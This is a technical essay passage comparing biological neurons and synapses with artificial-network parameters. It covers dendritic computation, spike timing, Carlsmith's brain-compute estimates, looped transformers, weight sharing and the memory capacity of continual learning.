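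The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple model that keeps track of time:

τ × d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V₀*) + *RI*

*V* is the voltage across the membrane, *V₀* its resting value, *I* the current from the synapses and *R* the membrane's resistance. Input pushes the voltage up, and between inputs the voltage leaks back towards rest, losing about 63% of the excess in each period τ. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage drops to a reset value.

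Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and each incoming spike adds 5 millivolts. Three spikes one millisecond apart raise the voltage to 5, then 9.8, then 14.3 millivolts above rest, and a fourth takes it over the threshold. If the same four spikes arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage reaches only 5, 8.0, 9.9 and 11.0, and the neuron does not fire. More spikes at that pace would not make it fire either, because the voltage would never rise above 12.7. An artificial unit that received only the number of spikes would respond the same way in both cases.

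An artificial unit can copy this behaviour if it also receives the spike times. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with a single hidden unit to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. The unit received the last 80 milliseconds of input, with a separate weight for every synapse at every millisecond. It scored 0.997 at predicting the neuron's spikes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

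That grid has 8,000 weights, 80 for each synapse. The copy needed that many because it had no memory of its own. But each synapse's weights faded exponentially with time, as the leak does, so 100 strengths and one shared time constant would have described them nearly as well.

### Rates and timing

In a rate code, only the number of spikes in some time window carries information. A timing code also uses when each spike occurs, for example how soon a neuron responds or whether two neurons fire together.

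Spike timing can carry much more information than spike count. When a neuron fires at random, once per second on average, the number of spikes in a second can carry about 1.9 bits. If the receiving neuron can place each spike to the nearest millisecond, the limit rises to about 11.4 bits, six times as much. Real neurons carry less than either limit because some of the variation is noise.

A timing code also needs fewer neurons than a rate code. When spikes arrive at random, a receiver needs 100 of them to estimate the firing rate to within about 10%, which takes 100 seconds at one spike per second. Sending that value in a tenth of a second would take 1,000 neurons firing at the same rate, with the receiver pooling their spikes. Those 1,000 neurons would match one artificial unit, which sends a precise number in a single step. A neuron could therefore be worth many units under a timing code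 but only a small fraction of one under a rate code.

Neuroscientists still disagree about how much the brain uses spike timing and how much it uses firing rates. Carlsmith cites clear cases of precise timing, such as the barn owl's use of tiny delays to locate a sound. One argument against timing is that a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. Also, in one large simulation, changing a single spike reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second. A brain that relied on exact spike times would have trouble coping with such sensitivity. But some of the variation between trials may reflect real changes in the state of the brain that experimenters cannot see. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts, but not all.

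### Imitating a pyramidal cell

The integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a single point, so it ignores where on the dendrites a spike arrives. In a pyramidal cell, location matters partly because of NMDA receptors. These channels open only if a synapse releases its transmitter while the voltage nearby is already raised, so neighbouring inputs that arrive together reinforce one another. Enough of these inputs together trigger an NMDA spike, a local surge in voltage. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reports that such a spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch. Other dendritic events can spread further, including the plateaus that store memories in the hippocampus.

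Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. They fed random spikes to the model's synapses, and each network had to predict the cell's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. Fully connected networks failed, but a network that scans across time succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. It predicted spikes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991 and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

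After they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, so most of the difficulty came from that one receptor type. In a smaller test of what the receptors contribute, four hidden units were enough to predict the response of one branch with nine synapses. One of the four responded to inputs that arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

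The seven-layer network has 9.2 million weights, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, and 1,278 inputs, according to Carlsmith's notes, or about 7,200 weights per input. If every synapse in the human neocortex took that many parameters to match, the full network would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸), about 400,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

### Human neurons are harder to copy

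The figure for human neurons might be higher still. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models based on living human tissue from epilepsy and tumour surgery. It focuses on pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, layers that are unusually thick in humans. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, each of these cells has about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite in humans, compared with 5.5 in rodents.

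In the models, a human cell could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, and a rat cell 14. At every depth tested, networks with 128 units per layer imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. Shapira and colleagues report a calculation in which a human cell stores ten times as much as a rodent cell. The two cells have 30,000 and 10,000 synapses, so if the human cell has the larger number, it stores only about three times as much per synapse. NMDA spikes also may not occur in all human neurons.

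Recordings from these cells also showed an unusual calcium spike in the dendrite, which is largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrinks as the input gets stronger. In simulations, this let one dendrite compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold can't do this, because if each input alone reaches the threshold, the two together exceed it.

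The standard solution uses three threshold units and six weights, so each of the dendrite's two synapses seems to be worth three weights. However, a single artificial unit can also solve the problem with two weights if its output rises and then falls as the total input grows. The advantage comes from the shape of the response, which a designer can change without adding parameters.

### Why the copy is so much larger than the cell

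Much of the 9.2 million comes from the way the copy represents time. Its first layer has a weight for each combination of 1,278 inputs, 35 time steps and 128 channels, or 5.7 million weights in total. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes another version with 31 million weights, mainly because that version divides time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond. The number of weights therefore depends on the chosen time resolution as well as on the neuron being copied.

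The rest is an upper bound, as Beniaguev and colleagues say. Training may have missed a smaller network that works equally well, and they tried only two types of network. Performance was close to its best with four layers. A much simpler model from 2003, with one layer of branches feeding a cell body, explained 94% of the variation in a simulated pyramidal cell's responses, compared with 82% for a model without branches. Unlike the networks, though, the simpler model did not have to match a spike train millisecond by millisecond.

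The answer also depends on which weights can learn. Beniaguev and colleagues assume that experience changes only the strengths of the input synapses. The copy's deeper layers represent the physics of the cell, which stays the same. All neurons of one type could then share one set of deeper weights, much as all the units in an ordinary network share one activation function. Such a network would store one number per synapse plus a few million shared ones for each cell type. It would need far more arithmetic than an ordinary network, but hardly more parameters.

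Neurons have some adjustable settings of their own, such as the firing threshold, but far fewer of these than synapses. Five extra settings would add 0.5% to the parameters of a neuron with 1,000 synapses, and 0.05% to one with 10,000. Dendrites could add more if learning also adjusted each branch, but their shape limits how many. If 1,000 inputs merge two at a time along a tree, they merge at 999 points, so an adjustable strength at every point would still give the neuron fewer than two parameters per synapse.

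Predicting everything a neuron does is also harder than reproducing only what is useful. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. The brain may discard most of the detail in a neuron's output, especially if the receiving neurons respond to firing rates. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing this directly by teaching a single neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that a neuron can use its complexity. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that one cortical neuron could do this.

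### Networks with artificial dendrites

Engineers can test whether dendrites are useful by building them into artificial networks. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) gave each unit separate branches that sample only part of the input. Their networks outperformed ordinary ones on several image tasks with significantly fewer weights, which suggests that a synapse on a dendrite is worth more than one parameter.

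In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues, including Poirazi, looked for the source of that gain. In their networks, each branch adds up its inputs and applies its own simple function, and the cell body adds up the branches. They compared networks with and without branches that had the same number of weights. For example, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 ordinary units has 262,144 weights, as does a layer with 128 inputs and 128 units with 16 branches each.

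On ImageNet, the branched versions of ResNet-18 did about as well as the original, as long as they kept at least a quarter of its units. The same was true after Wu and colleagues removed 85% of the weights, and in further tests on Transformers and speech recognition. They attribute most of the earlier gains in capacity to sparse connections, which a network can have without dendrites. In this comparison, one neuron with 16 branches is worth four ordinary units, but it has four times as many synapses as each unit has weights, so a synapse is still worth about one parameter.

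Dendrites reduce the number of signals that have to travel between layers. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that a chip uses about 64,000 times as much energy to fetch two numbers from memory as to add them. Long axons also use a lot of energy in a brain, so branched neurons would have had an evolutionary advantage even if they learn no more per synapse.

Dendritic branches may help more when a network has to learn several tasks. *Avoiding Catastrophe* reports that a three-layer network with active dendrites and sparse activity far outperformed an ordinary three-layer network with 500,000 more weights when both learned a variety of tasks by trial and error. In the ordinary network, corrections for one task interfered with another, and the extra weights didn't fix this. For this problem, a synapse may not be equivalent to any fixed number of weights.

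### Training networks that spike

Networks of simple spiking units can show whether communicating in spikes is a disadvantage. Backpropagation can't train them directly because a spike is all-or-nothing. In the first example, the neuron's voltage was 14.3 after three inputs and the threshold was 15. A slightly stronger synapse might raise the voltage to 14.4, but the neuron would still not fire, so the slope of its output is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps and the slope is infinite. Backpropagation can't use either slope to work out how to change a weight.

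A surrogate gradient avoids this by replacing the slope with a made-up one. The network produces real spikes on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the computer uses a smooth function such as

slope = 1 / (1 + |*V* − threshold|)²

with voltages in millivolts. At 14.3 the surrogate slope is 0.35, and at 5 it is 0.008. Synapses onto neurons that nearly fired, or only just fired, therefore get the largest corrections. The error also has to travel back through the earlier time steps, since the voltage depends on past inputs.

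QKFormer, a spiking network from 2024, reached 85.65% accuracy on ImageNet with about 65 million parameters. An earlier spiking Transformer of about the same size reached roughly 75%, so network design mattered a great deal. Ordinary image networks with somewhat more parameters score in the same range as QKFormer, so the all-or-nothing signals of spiking networks don't seem to require many extra weights on this task.

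Spiking image networks provide limited evidence about the value of spike timing, because they usually process a picture in only a few time steps. Over four steps, a unit can send anywhere from zero to four spikes, so its spike count can serve as a coarse version of an ordinary artificial unit's output. Still photographs also contain no timing information for the network to use.

Spiking language models are further behind. A Chinese group released SpikingBrain in September 2025 in versions with 7 and 76 billion parameters. The larger has less than 3% as many parameters as Kimi K3. The smaller started from the weights of an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5, so it did not have to learn everything using spikes. The group reported results comparable to ordinary open models.

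Al Mubasher and Awad note that large spiking networks still depend on surrogate gradients, so these results help show what resources a spiking signal requires, but not how well a brain-like rule would train such a network.

### Carlsmith's count of operations

If dendrites and timing mostly add arithmetic and not parameters, they should have a larger effect on estimates of the brain's speed. Carlsmith's estimate, which forecasters later built on, starts with the spikes that arrive at synapses:

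synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second. Older estimates often assumed 10 or 100 spikes per second, but one study of the brain's energy use put the cortical average at 0.16 and found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

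The low estimate for each spike arrival is one FLOP, a single addition, because a spike is either present or absent and so needs no multiplication. The high estimate is 100 FLOP, which covers a published figure of 40 FLOP for how a synapse's effect rises and fades over time, plus some allowance for whatever else the simple model leaves out. The total is then 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The range spans a factor of 10,000. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of 10, and the FLOP per spike contributes a factor of 100. Using AI Impacts' count of 180 to 320 trillion synapses would narrow the range to about 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁶, and the FLOP per spike would then account for a larger share of it.

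That calculation covers what happens at the synapses. A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires, and the amount of computation this takes depends on how much detail the model includes. Carlsmith compared several models for 100 billion neurons.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP for each time step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
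| Izhikevich's spiking neuron, two short equations | 13 every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, which models the membrane's channels | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | About 10 million every millisecond | 10²¹ |

The choice of neuron model changes the answer by a factor of 100 million, far more than anything in the synapse calculation. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin–Huxley is already more detailed than necessary and uses it as his upper estimate. His range stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ only because he sets the last row aside, on the grounds that simpler models predict many neurons fairly well, the result was new, and a smaller network might do the same job. He still calls dendritic computation probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions take.

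The totals also depend on how often a computer must update the model. The synapse estimate includes computation only for spikes, while the table includes it for every time step, whether or not the neuron fires. Updating every synapse each millisecond would mean 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spike arrivals. The total also rises if each dendritic branch needs an update every millisecond. Christiano suggested reducing the computation by collecting a neuron's inputs over several steps and then computing its output for the whole period.

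Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Moving from the first figure to the second would require a computer a million times faster, but almost no extra parameters if neurons of the same type can share the weights that describe their dendrites.

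## Can recurrence take the place of size?

Recurrence can let a circuit compute more with the synapses it already has, as dendrites do for a single neuron. Activity loops back through the same connections, so one set of synapses can process a signal several times, whereas a network without loops needs new weights for every stage. If each loop were as useful as a new set of weights, a brain that looped ten times during a task could do it with a tenth of the connections.

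### Counting a loop

A designer can make a network deeper by stacking *k* different blocks of layers, or by running one block *k* times and feeding each output back in as the next input. If each block has *P* parameters, the loop stores only *P* parameters instead of the stack's *kP*, but both designs need about 2*kP* operations for each word or image, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per pass.

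A loop that runs one block *k* times can be unrolled into a stack of *k* identical blocks, so a stack of *k* blocks can do whatever the loop can. The reverse is not true, because the blocks in a stack can differ. A loop should therefore be worth between one and *k* blocks, depending on the task.

Suppose a network has to find out whether two squares of a maze are connected, and each pass through a block marks every open square next to a marked one. Running one block 100 times will find any route of up to 100 squares. Without recurrence, the network would need 100 blocks that all contained the same rule, so on this task one repeated block can do the work of 100 separate ones. Recalling capital cities depends on how much information the weights can store, which recurrence doesn't increase. A block of 100 million 16-bit weights holds at most 1.6 billion bits however often it runs, while eight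 separate blocks can hold 12.8 billion.

### A hundred steps

Neurons are slow, which limits how many steps a brain can take in sequence. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond, yet people make complex judgements in a few hundred. At 5 milliseconds per step, a half-second judgement allows about 100 steps. AI programs of the time took millions of steps, so Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do a great deal in parallel.

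People can report an animal in a natural scene as soon as 250 milliseconds after it appears, and can move their eyes selectively after only 100 to 120 milliseconds, according to *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* Kar et al. (2019) cite an estimate that neighbouring stages of the cortex's object-recognition path are 10 to 15 milliseconds apart. At that pace, a signal could pass through 8 to 12 stages in 120 milliseconds, and fewer once the time taken by the eye and the muscles is subtracted.

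*Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* notes that feedback can affect the area below in as little as 10 milliseconds. A round trip between two neighbouring areas would then take 20 to 25 milliseconds, so a quarter of a second would leave time for several loops.

The hundred-step limit applies only to quick judgements. Someone who thinks for a minute has time for about 6,000 steps of 10 milliseconds each. But a language model also loops when it writes out its reasoning, since each word becomes input for the next pass through the same weights. A model with 60 layers reaches 6,000 steps after about 100 words, so looping during long thought doesn't give brains an advantage over such a model.

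The limit also gives brains a reason to be large that doesn't apply to computers. When a brain doesn't have time to do computations in sequence, it has to do them in parallel, which takes more neurons. Chips run each step much faster, so an artificial network can replace some of its width with depth.

### Do hard images need loops?

If the cortex uses loops as extra layers, it should take longer to process difficult images. To find such images, Kar et al. showed monkeys 1,320 pictures for a tenth of a second each and had them choose which of two objects each one contained. They gave the same task to AlexNet, an eight-layer network without loops. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about as well as it did on 149 control images.

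The team recorded from 424 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. For each image, they measured when a simple classifier could identify the object from the recorded activity as accurately as the monkeys did. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. The neurons began responding to both kinds at the same time, to within a fifth of a millisecond, so the delay arose after the signal arrived. An extra 30 milliseconds is enough for two or three more stages of processing.

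AlexNet's units predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the early activity but less than 20% in the late activity. Networks with more than 20 layers and a recurrent network with only four areas both predicted the late activity better. This fits the idea that repeated processing in the cortex achieves what extra layers achieve in a deeper network. But Kar et al. did not switch off any feedback, so they could not tell whether the loops run between areas or inside the inferior temporal cortex.

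Tests on artificial networks give less reason to think that loops save parameters. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks with between 4.5 and 110 million parameters on pictures of objects in clutter, behind blobs or with parts missing. People did worse on the hard versions when a scrambled image followed immediately. This is a common way to disrupt recurrent processing, so the pictures probably engaged loops in the brain.

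Maniquet and colleagues found that recurrence made no reliable difference to the networks' accuracy after controlling for size. Larger networks did better, especially on the hard pictures, where the correlation between size and accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.55 on the easy ones. Many of the recurrent connections had their own weights, so adding them made a network larger as well as effectively deeper. Networks without recurrence did about as well when they had extra layers and a similar number of parameters. With only 15 networks, they could have missed a moderate benefit, but a recurrent weight does not seem to improve accuracy on this task as much as several ordinary weights would.

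Feedback may be useful for reasons other than depth. Tugsbayar et al. (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences during audiovisual integration*, built networks that combine sight and sound, with feedback that turns the responses of lower areas up or down. When the wiring followed that of the human brain, the networks favoured vision flexibly, much as people do. *eLife*'s editors described the benefits for learning and robustness as "modest but meaningful". This bias affects how a network settles conflicts between the senses, but it is not evidence that the network needs fewer parameters.

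### What a loop is worth in a language model

Language models provide a more direct measurement. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained Transformers that all did 20 layers' worth of computation. The first two and last two layers ran once. Between those layers, the ordinary models had 16 different layers, while the looped models had a block of eight layers run twice, four layers run four times or two layers run eight times.

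They fitted one scaling law to all 116 training runs, with the number of parameters replaced by

effective parameters = *N*(once) + *k*^φ × *N*(loop)

where *N*(once) counts the parameters that run once, *N*(loop) counts those in the loop, and *k* is the number of passes. If φ is 1, every pass is as good as a new block, and if φ is 0, extra passes add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. For a block of 100 million parameters, that gives:

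| Passes | Parameters stored | Operations per word | Parameters in a stack of the same depth | Ordinary parameters the loop is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 0.2 billion | 100 million | 100 million |
| 2 | 100 million | 0.4 billion | 200 million | 138 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 0.8 billion | 400 million | 189 million |
| 8 | 100 million | 1.6 billion | 800 million | 260 million |

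In one example from Schwethelm and colleagues, a model with 410 million parameters in total and four passes performs about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion. Looping therefore saves about 30% of the parameters but uses about 70% more computation. When the researchers gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation, the models with four passes gave the correct next word 5 to 8% less probability, on average, than the ordinary ones. The gap remained in a test with about 20 times as much computation.

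The value of φ depends on how the model is built and trained. Adding a second parallel stream of activity between passes raised it to 0.65, making four passes worth 2.5 blocks. Sending errors back through only the last half of the passes lowered it to 0.38, making four passes worth 1.7 blocks. Brains may be closer to the second case, because a synapse has no exact record of earlier activity for a delayed error to act on.

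A power law has no ceiling, so it implies that enough passes could replace any number of parameters. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, found that the gain levels off. They proposed

effective parameters = *N* + κ₁ × *N*(loop) × (1 − e^(−(*k* − 1)/κ₂))

where *N* is the total number of parameters, κ₁ sets the ceiling and κ₂ sets how quickly the gain approaches it. If κ₁ were 1.5 and κ₂ were 3, four passes would add 0.95 blocks' worth of parameters, eight would add 1.35, and no number of passes would add more than 1.5. The team fitted several formulas to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the error with 16. The typical miss was 0.009 for the formula with a ceiling, 0.031 for the power law and 0.257 for a formula in which every pass counts fully.

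The ceiling is higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Each pass can use different experts, so looping can reach weights that earlier passes left idle. The cortex may be more like this kind of model than one that uses all its weights on every pass, since its neurons fire rarely.

The same study compared a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters to an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, each trained with the same amount of computation. With four passes, the looped model scored 41.5% on school mathematics problems, against 42.9% for the larger model, and 31.5% against 29.8% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 27.1% against 39.8%. The looped model also needed about 1.5 times as much computation per word when in use.

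We would expect this if loops help with reasoning but can't store facts. However, the looped model had been trained on half as much text, about 3 trillion words and word-pieces against 6 trillion, which may explain part of the gap in knowledge. In Schwethelm and colleagues' smaller models, by contrast, sharing weights worsened knowledge test scores less than overall error, and they saw no consistent effect on reasoning. The limit on storage still holds, but it is unclear how soon a real model reaches it.

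The best number of passes also depends on how much computation and memory are available. *Parcae* (2026) reports that, for a model of fixed size, the best number rises with the computation available for training, while extra passes after training help less and less. According to the law fitted by Chen and colleagues, looping is better when memory is tight, and adding experts is better when it is not. With 3 gigabytes for weights, the best design looped twice, and with 10 gigabytes it did not loop. Loops might suit a brain for a similar reason, because it has limited room for wiring.

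These results suggest that if the cortex ran a signal through each synapse eight times during a judgement, and its loops worked as well as those in the language models, a synapse would be equivalent to about 2.6 parameters in a network without loops, or about one parameter in a network that looped just as often. Recurrence doesn't change Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, because he counted every spike that arrives at a synapse, including those from loops.

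The largest looped language models that Schwethelm and colleagues mention have about 3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Kimi K3, so the exponent might differ at larger sizes.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Some puzzle-solving networks seem to benefit far more from recurrence. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 27 million parameters and two modules, modelled on how brain areas work at different speeds. An ordinary recurrent network tends to settle early, after which further passes change almost nothing. In this network, the fast module runs for several steps until its activity begins to settle, and then the slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point.

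On hard Sudoku puzzles, making an ordinary Transformer deeper helped but making it wider did not, so for this task more parameters per layer can't replace depth. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved nearly all of the puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples. It also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model of the time, scored 34.5%.

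ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested the model on hidden puzzles. According to its report *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the model scored 32% on those and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also replaced parts of the model to see which ones mattered. An ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters came within about five points of the original, so the two brain-inspired modules contributed little. Even that gap may not come from the modules' design, because the original did more computation with its 27 million parameters.

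Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's work back in to refine its answer. A single refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. But most of the loop's benefit came from training with it, not from the extra depth it adds when the model solves a puzzle. A model trained with up to 16 passes and then limited to one still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

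The small parameter count is also less impressive than it looks. The model identifies each puzzle by a label and trains on the worked examples of the same puzzles it is tested on. ARC Prize found that training on those puzzles alone, without 560 others, lowered the score only from 41% to 31%. The weights mostly hold solutions to particular puzzles, and the model can't solve a new one without more training. Its size isn't comparable to a language model's, because a language model needs parameters for a vast range of other things.

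Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the model can fail even a puzzle with one unknown cell. Its answers became correct suddenly at one critical step, rather than improving steadily from pass to pass. They concluded that the model seems to guess, which makes its passes a poor match for successive steps of reasoning.

The Tiny Recursive Model has only about 7 million parameters, in a single network, but takes a lot of computation to train. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, which gave it a first-place paper award. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training it took more than 48 hours on four H100 graphics chips. Each H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so four could do up to 7 × 10²⁰ in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues used a similar amount,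 5 × 10²⁰ to 10²¹, to train language models that use 300 million to a billion parameters for each word.

### One weight in many places

Many artificial networks also reuse weights across space, whereas a brain needs a separate copy for each position. A convolution applies the same small filter of weights at every position in an image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 3 by 3 filter uses nine parameters in place of about 450,000 separate connections.

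ResNet-50, the 25-million-weight network from the tests of learning rules, performs about 4 billion multiplications per image, so it uses each weight about 160 times on average. If it were wired like a brain, with one connection for each multiplication, it would have about 4 billion connections, and each would count as only about 1/160 of a parameter. Reuse is greatest in the first layer, which applies its filters at 12,544 positions, compared with 49 in the last group of convolutional layers. A connection should therefore count as the smallest fraction of a parameter in the early visual areas.

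The true reduction factor is probably smaller than 160. People see sharply only in a small central patch, so the cortex doesn't need the same number of detectors everywhere. Eye movements also bring different objects to the same central circuits one after another, so those circuits reuse their synapses over time. Separate copies of a detector can also specialise, for instance in the sky above or the ground below, which a shared filter can't do.

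Separate copies of a filter also need more training images than one shared filter, because each copy learns only from its own position in the image, while a shared filter learns from every position. If a useful edge appears at 1% of positions, a shared filter gets about 500 examples from a single image, while each copy gets about one example per 100 images. The brain might need fewer images if genes or early development set up roughly the right detectors beforehand.

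Transformers also apply the same weights at every position in a text. Schwethelm and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 words and word-pieces, so every weight outside the loops acted 2,048 times on each sequence. The brain can also reuse synapses for language, because a person reads or hears words one after another. A synapse could therefore seem worth dozens of times less in a comparison based on vision than in one based on language, even if the synapses in both areas were equally good.

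## What does learning continuously cost in memory capacity?

Engineers usually train a network on a fixed set of examples, mostly in shuffled order, and freeze its weights before use. A brain probably doesn't separate learning from use, as Etter points out. It has most experiences once, in the order they happen, and each new one changes synapses that may already hold years-old memories. If a brain needs extra synapses to protect those memories, a frozen network could hold the same knowledge with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

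### Why the order of learning matters

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. A network with two weights is enough to produce it. The network multiplies two inputs by its weights and adds the results, and it has two examples to learn:

- Example A has inputs 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2.
- Example B has inputs 1 and 0, and the right answer is 0.

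Weights of 0 and 2 get both examples right. Suppose both weights start at zero. Gradient descent on A alone raises them equally, to 1 and 1, which gives the right answer. Gradient descent on B alone then lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second weight's input in B is zero. B is now right, but the answer to A has dropped from 2 to 1. The slope of B's error contains no information about A, so nothing stops the learner from changing a weight that A depends on.

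Each further round of training on A and then B halves the remaining error, so after ten rounds the answer to A is within 0.002 of the correct value. Shuffled training works for the same reason, since training on old examples corrects errors introduced by new ones, and vice versa. A learner that sees A only once keeps half of what it learned from it.

*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) describes the standard demonstration of forgetting, which uses handwritten digits. A network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on through five pairs. Once it has learned the second pair, its accuracy on the first falls close to chance. The same network can learn all ten digits if it trains on them together, so it has enough weights, and the forgetting comes from how the learning algorithm stores new information.

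Everyday experience is more like the five separate tasks than the shuffled set. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) notes that nobody sees day and night driving scenes in random order, yet people who learn to drive in snow don't forget how to drive on a clear road.

### How new memories overwrite old ones

A network can also forget because it is full. The best-known early model of memory is the Hopfield network, in which every neuron connects to every other and a Hebbian rule stores patterns of activity. It can hold about 0.138 random patterns per neuron, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Beyond that limit, it loses all the stored patterns at once. Letting old memories fade prevents this by keeping the load below the limit.

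In the early 1990s the physicist Daniel Amit led an attempt to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store almost nothing. Fusi traces the failure to the assumption, in the models of the 1980s, that synapses could grow without limit. If each memory moves a synapse one unit up or down at random, the synapse's typical strength after *t* memories is √*t* units, so storing ten billion memories requires a range of around 100,000 units in each direction. Bartol and colleagues estimated that a real synapse can take 26 distinguishable sizes.

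The loss of memory capacity from a limited range of strengths is easiest to calculate for a synapse with only two strengths, +1 and −1. Suppose *N* such synapses store a stream of unrelated memories. Each memory assigns +1 to a random half of the synapses and −1 to the other half, and each synapse takes its assigned strength with probability *q*.

To measure how much of a memory is left, multiply each synapse's strength by the strength that the memory called for, and add up the products. If no trace remained, the products would be random and the total would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √*N*. This is the noise. Just after storage, the synapses that obeyed all match the memory and the rest match only by chance, so the total averages *qN*. This is the signal. Every later memory rewrites each synapse with probability *q*, so after *t* more memories a fraction (1 − *q*)^*t* of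 the synapses is untouched. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

SNR(*t*) = *q*√*N* × (1 − *q*)^*t*

The memory is lost when this ratio falls below a threshold, such as 1. With ten billion synapses, √*N* is 100,000. If *q* is 0.5, the ratio starts at 50,000, halves with each new memory and reaches 1 after about 16. Ten billion times as many synapses would extend that only to about 32, because the number of memories grows with the logarithm of *N*. *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* credits this result to Tsodyks and to Amit and Fusi, whose best-known paper on it appeared in 1994.

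Synapses that seldom change keep memories for longer. The lifetime is longest when *q* is about 2.7/√*N*, where it reaches √*N*/2.7, or about 37,000 memories. But the ratio then starts at only 2.7, so even a new memory is barely detectable, however many synapses there are. Theorists call this conflict between storing new memories strongly and keeping old ones the plasticity–stability tradeoff.

Giving each synapse more strengths can increase the number of memories stored, but Fusi reports that the total still grows only with the logarithm of *N*. If a synapse has to pass through *m* states to cross its range, the gain is at most *m*²-fold, or 676-fold for 26 states.

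### Synapses with hidden states

A synapse could avoid the tradeoff by keeping a record of its history as well as a strength. Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed one version of this, the cascade model, in 2005. When a strong synapse in the model receives another signal to strengthen, its strength stays the same, but it moves into a hidden state in which it is harder to weaken. If each hidden state were half as changeable as the one before, a synapse ten states deep would respond to only about one signal in a thousand. A synapse therefore stays flexible just after a change and becomes rigid as further signals push it the same way. Experiments give this some support, since real synapses become more resistant to weakening after a long series of strengthenings.

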